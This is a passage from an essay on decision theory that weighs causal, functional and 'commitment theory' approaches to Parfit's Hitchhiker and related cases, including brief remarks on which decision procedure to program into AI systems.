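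### Judging acts and judging agents

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill borrows two distinctions from moral philosophy. One concerns what we evaluate, which he calls the evaluative focal point. We usually evaluate acts, but we can also evaluate characters, motives, beliefs or sets of rules. A theory may assess some of these directly and others indirectly. Brad Hooker, for example, judges sets of rules by their consequences, but judges an act by whether it conforms to the best set. On Hooker's view, the right act can have worse consequences than an available alternative. Gauthier's early view of the traveller is similar, with dispositions in place of rules.

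The other distinction is between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmating the other player's king, but someone who thought about nothing else would play badly. Good players also rely on advice such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian might think that the right act is always the one that produces the most wellbeing, but do more good by keeping promises and almost never lying than by trying to calculate the results of every act. Someone could even act rightly by the utilitarian criterion all their life without having heard of utilitarianism.

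MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria for evaluating acts. Yudkowsky and Soares usually defend FDT by pointing to how well its followers do. MacAskill thinks this is a question about decision procedures, so he finds it odd that they present the three theories as rivals. He also thinks none of the three would be the best procedure for a human being, because nobody's brain could do the calculations every moment. He is glad to rely mostly on rough rules of thumb.

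### Global CDT

MacAskill suggests using one theory to evaluate everything. Under what he calls global expected utility theory, the right act is the one that maximises expected utility, and the same standard applies to dispositions and any other focal point. Global CDT is the version that counts only causal effects.

MacAskill says this handles Parfit's Hitchhiker. With the usual figures, being a payer improves the traveller's prospects in the desert by $979,010, but once he is in town, paying costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing. So he should be someone who pays, but the payment itself is irrational. MacAskill doesn't like the label "rational irrationality" because it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational.

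These verdicts also apply at different times. Once the traveller is in town, Global CDT can evaluate his disposition again, and the answer depends on whether he will need another lift. Suppose that he can remain a payer only by paying now, and let f be the chance that he will someday meet another driver like this one. Remaining a payer is worth the $1,000 if

f × $979,010 > $1,000,

which holds when f is above about 0.1%. In that case, paying is also the right act, because it preserves a useful disposition. If he will never need another lift, Global CDT no longer recommends the disposition or the payment. It therefore never tells him to pay merely because being a payer saved his life.

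### Schmied's "commitment theory"

Schmied's July 2026 essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, proposes another way to reconcile the two positions. All sides accept that we would sometimes benefit from binding ourselves in advance. Schmied argues that since we can't foresee every such situation, we could make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound ourselves to do. Schmied calls this "the great commitment" and proposes that FDT's defenders have really been studying what it covers. We would then use decision theory to work out which choices are rational, and commitment theory to work out when to make our future selves choose irrationally.

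In Schmied's version of the hitchhiker case, the traveller made this commitment before going into the desert. At the cash machine, he thinks paying is obviously irrational but can't imagine walking away. Schmied argues that this is psychologically possible, since people often get up early just because they told themselves to the night before.

Schmied claims that commitment theory gives the same practical advice as FDT without calling the payment rational or claiming that the traveller can affect the past. The advice is the same even in Bomb, where someone who has made the great commitment takes the box with the bomb and burns. One reader of Schmied's blog would give up a few hundred dollars to keep such a commitment, but said "my past self is on his own" if keeping it meant burning to death.

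Another reader worried about locking in a bad commitment. Schmied answered that the great commitment is deliberately vague, so if it seems to require something crazy, you can decide that you never meant that. The vagueness makes the commitment safer to adopt but less useful in the desert. If the traveller can decide in town that he never meant to include paying drivers, he hasn't bound himself to pay, and a driver who is good at predicting behaviour will notice.

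Schmied doesn't think the truce works in the end. In the essay, Schmied describes commitment theory as a way to make FDT's advice less counterintuitive, and says that FDT's defenders are closer to the truth. Schmied's series *Decision theory and metaphysics* treats commitment theory as a starting point for discussion, then defends the metaphysical claims that the theory was meant to avoid. Schmied thinks we need such claims, perhaps about alternate realities, to explain why burning would be the correct choice and not just one we had committed ourselves to.

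In a comment on Schmied's essay, Wei Dai objects to giving up the word "rational". Dai argues that we shouldn't accept that we need to force our future selves to be irrational until we have ruled out a better account of rationality, one that would let us always act rationally. Schmied suggests that rationality might have two facets, one for each theory. Dai asks whether there is any reason to think so, other than that it might make FDT easier to accept.

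### What is decision theory for?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano also thinks much of the dispute is about words. In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, a transcript from an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he separates two disagreements. One is over whether to count only the causal effects of an act or also what it is evidence for. The other, which he considers largely semantic, is over whether to be updateless. He thinks people who disagree about this have different ideas of "the project of decision theory".

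People who build AI systems are trying to work out how a machine should make decisions. Christiano hopes that nobody thinks they should build one that follows CDT, and says that causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend it, because building one would have bad consequences. If a robot will need lifts from drivers who can inspect its program, as in the hitchhiker case, its program causally affects whether they help. A designer who follows CDT would therefore program the robot to pay.

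Yudkowsky and Soares expect such situations to be common for AI systems, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. MacAskill accepts that what to program into an AI is a serious question, but he expects the answer to be much messier than CDT, EDT or FDT and to depend on the machine's surroundings and computing power.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks this question isn't part of decision theory. He says decision theories tell us which choices are rational, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI, and that people who care only about programming shouldn't claim to have a better decision theory than philosophers. A reader of his essay accused him of winning the argument by definition.

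However, Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the wider definition, because they also claim to answer the philosophers' question. They present FDT as a "normative principle for action" and suggest that it may be the correct theory of rational choice. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed on Schmied's blog that CDT is right about acts and FDT about algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that this misunderstands FDT, which evaluates the outputs of a fixed algorithm and doesn't compare algorithms as though the agent could swap one for another. A traveller who has reached town can therefore use FDT to decide whether to pay. So MacAskill's description fits FDT itself less well than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for it, which appeals to how well its followers do.

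Christiano also mentions a disagreement that isn't semantic. If he were at the cash machine, he would take seriously the possibility that he existed only in the mind of someone predicting him. As in the earlier cases with simulations, this could give even a causal decision theorist a reason to pay. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this idea extends. For several ways of assigning beliefs about who and where one is, including one that doesn't model the world as running simulations, they prove that under certain conditions the policies CDT recommends include the ones that were best in advance. The two sides could then agree on what to do without agreeing on what makes it rational. But a traveller who is sure that he is the real one and that the driver has already decided wouldn't have this reason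 to pay.

### CDT's advice to stop following CDT

Under both truces, CDT can recommend that people stop following it. Defenders of FDT think a theory that does this is defective.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the advice with two offers to a follower of CDT. She eagerly accepts an offer to bind her to take one box in Newcomb's problem before the predictor makes a prediction, because this makes the predictor more likely to fill the box. She turns down an offer to bind her to give up smoking, in the story where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, because it wouldn't protect her from cancer. CDT therefore recommends abandoning itself only where doing so has good effects.

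MacAskill's comparison with utilitarianism suggests that this is harmless. Utilitarianism could still be true even if utilitarians would do more good by not thinking about it. The chess example makes the same point, but the hitchhiker case is different. Chess players use rules of thumb because they can't calculate every line of play, so a player who sees a checkmate in one move ignores the advice about her queen and plays it. The traveller in town is certain that keeping the money is better for him, but being a payer requires him to pay anyway. A closer comparison would be a tournament that gives an extra queen to anyone who would later pass up a checkmate.

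Parfit argued that a theory can survive this kind of conflict, but some academic work outside the debate about FDT also treats self-undermining as a defect in a theory. *Choosing How to Choose* (2025) considers strategies for picking among the options that a decision theory permits. It finds that under the statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, these strategies are always rational by the theory's own standards. However, Savage's theory assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely the possible states of the world are, and the driver's response to the traveller's disposition breaks that assumption.

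### Why CDT doesn't recommend FDT

If CDT recommended switching to FDT, the two sides could at least agree on what kind of agent to become. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein explain why it doesn't. Suppose a program that follows CDT is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma with its copy. CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself now so that it will cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If the copy already exists, CDT gives it no reason to make the change, because rewriting one program has no effect on the other, even though two identical programs will reach the same conclusion about whether to rewrite themselves.

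According to Soares and Fallenstein, under CDT an agent at time t should adopt a rule that always chooses whatever would have been best given the causal effects as they stood at t. Defenders of FDT call this rule "son-of-CDT". An agent who follows it takes account of predictions that adopting the rule could still influence, but ignores the connection between adopting it and earlier predictions.

The difference shows up if the traveller adopts son-of-CDT at noon and could then meet either of two drivers. The first reads his face at one o'clock. The change at noon affects what she sees, so he will pay her. The second filmed him at breakfast and can tell from the film, with 99% accuracy, whether he would pay her that evening, even allowing for any change he makes at noon. Changing at noon can't alter the film, so son-of-CDT tells him to refuse, and his expected loss if he meets her is $990,000.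 Under FDT, he would pay the second driver too, because the film depends on how he reasons, and his expected loss would be $10,990.

Yudkowsky made this objection to Schmied, adding that son-of-CDT "loses all precommitment races", meaning contests to commit before the other side does. Schmied replied that this hardly matters for people. It would matter only if someone had predicted you before you made the great commitment, and accurately enough to distinguish a person who would make it from one who would adopt FDT. This seems right about nearly everyone's life so far, but Schmied is still conceding that the advice isn't always the same.

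### Is the inconsistency rational?

Burgess and Joyce, the causal decision theorists whom Yudkowsky and Soares cite, accept that CDT recommends one thing before a prediction and another afterwards. Their position makes sense if, as Joyce thinks, rationality concerns only what an act is likely to cause given the agent's present evidence. CDT applies the same test in the desert and in town, and gets different answers because the traveller's situation has changed. Joyce also thinks that people can rationally choose acts they know they will regret, so a choice isn't irrational just because an earlier or later self would object to it.

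FDT doesn't have this inconsistency. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a follower of FDT who has just received a blackmail letter wouldn't want to switch to CDT for long enough to pay, because when she imagines being someone who pays, she imagines getting more letters. They say that, as far as they know, FDT always endorses itself in fair problems.

This is an advantage, but a theory can endorse itself and still be terrible. The rule "Never pay anyone, and never change this rule" always recommends itself, yet a hitchhiker who follows it dies in the desert. FDT also passes the test partly because the test uses FDT's own way of imagining alternatives. Someone who thinks the blackmailed woman should now take the letter as given will also think she should take it as given when deciding whether to switch theories.

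In the hitchhiker case, any theory must either violate Guaranteed Payoffs or imply that some travellers would do better by abandoning the theory. Guaranteed Payoffs is MacAskill's principle that someone certain of every payoff should take the highest. It requires a self-interested traveller who has reached town to refuse to pay, so a theory that requires him to pay violates it. If a theory satisfies the principle, a traveller still in the desert who could change his disposition would do better by abandoning that theory. MacAskill thinks violating the principle is worse, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it is worse for a theory to imply that people should abandon it.

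### A traveller who never made a commitment

To see whether the two sides still disagree once we separate their questions, we need a case where someone can no longer benefit from changing her disposition. Suppose a woman passes out in the desert. A driver who is right 99% of the time about who would pay for a rescue judges from her face that she would, and takes her to town. She has made no promises or plans, and has never heard of decision theory. She wakes up beside a cash machine, learns all this, and asks whether she should give the driver $1,000. She cares only about herself, she is sure that she isn't a simulation, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

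| View | Advice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, including Global CDT | Keep the money | If she had been someone who would take this advice, she would probably have died |
| McClennen's resolute choice | Keep the money, because she has no plan to carry out | She would have had to pay if she had planned to, although the driver would have treated her the same |
| Commitment theory | Keep the money, unless she should honour a commitment she never made | It either differs from FDT or needs a new reason to pay |
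| FDT and UDT | Pay | She loses $1,000 and gains nothing from now on |

Commitment theory has the most trouble here. Schmied's traveller is relieved to have made the great commitment before going into the desert. The woman made no such commitment, and making it now would gain her nothing. If it covered the driver, it would cost her $1,000, so by CDT's standard she should leave him out of it. Hers is also one of the rare cases that Schmied set aside, in which somebody accurately predicts an agent before she has committed to anything. If we say that she should act as though she had made the commitment, we are giving her FDT's advice and can no longer explain it by her loyalty to her past self.

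A commenter on Schmied's blog suggests a way to do without an actual commitment, based on the philosopher Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. We choose a "critical point" in the past and ask what disposition an ideally rational person would have adopted then, given what the agent knew at the time. The woman should pay if the critical point comes before the driver looked at her, but keep the money if it comes after she woke up. So we need a reason to choose the earlier point, much as Meacham needed a way to say which probabilities count as initial.

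The two sides disagree about whether the hitchhiker should pay. It could be true both that keeping the money is the rational act and that the best decision procedure would have her pay, but she still has to decide whether to hand it over. If FDT's defenders would tell her to keep the money, they would differ from MacAskill only in how they use the word "rational". But Yudkowsky and Soares would tell her to pay, as would Schmied, who thinks that FDT's defenders are right about which act is correct. The disagreement is still narrower than it first appears, since both sides would have wanted her to be someone who would pay when the driver found her.

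Under CDT, the hitchhiker should abandon CDT while she is in the desert, because the change could affect the driver's decision. That doesn't settle whether she should pay him once she is in town. Nobody will predict her again, so under CDT she no longer has a reason to change, and its followers can recommend both keeping the money and continuing to follow CDT.
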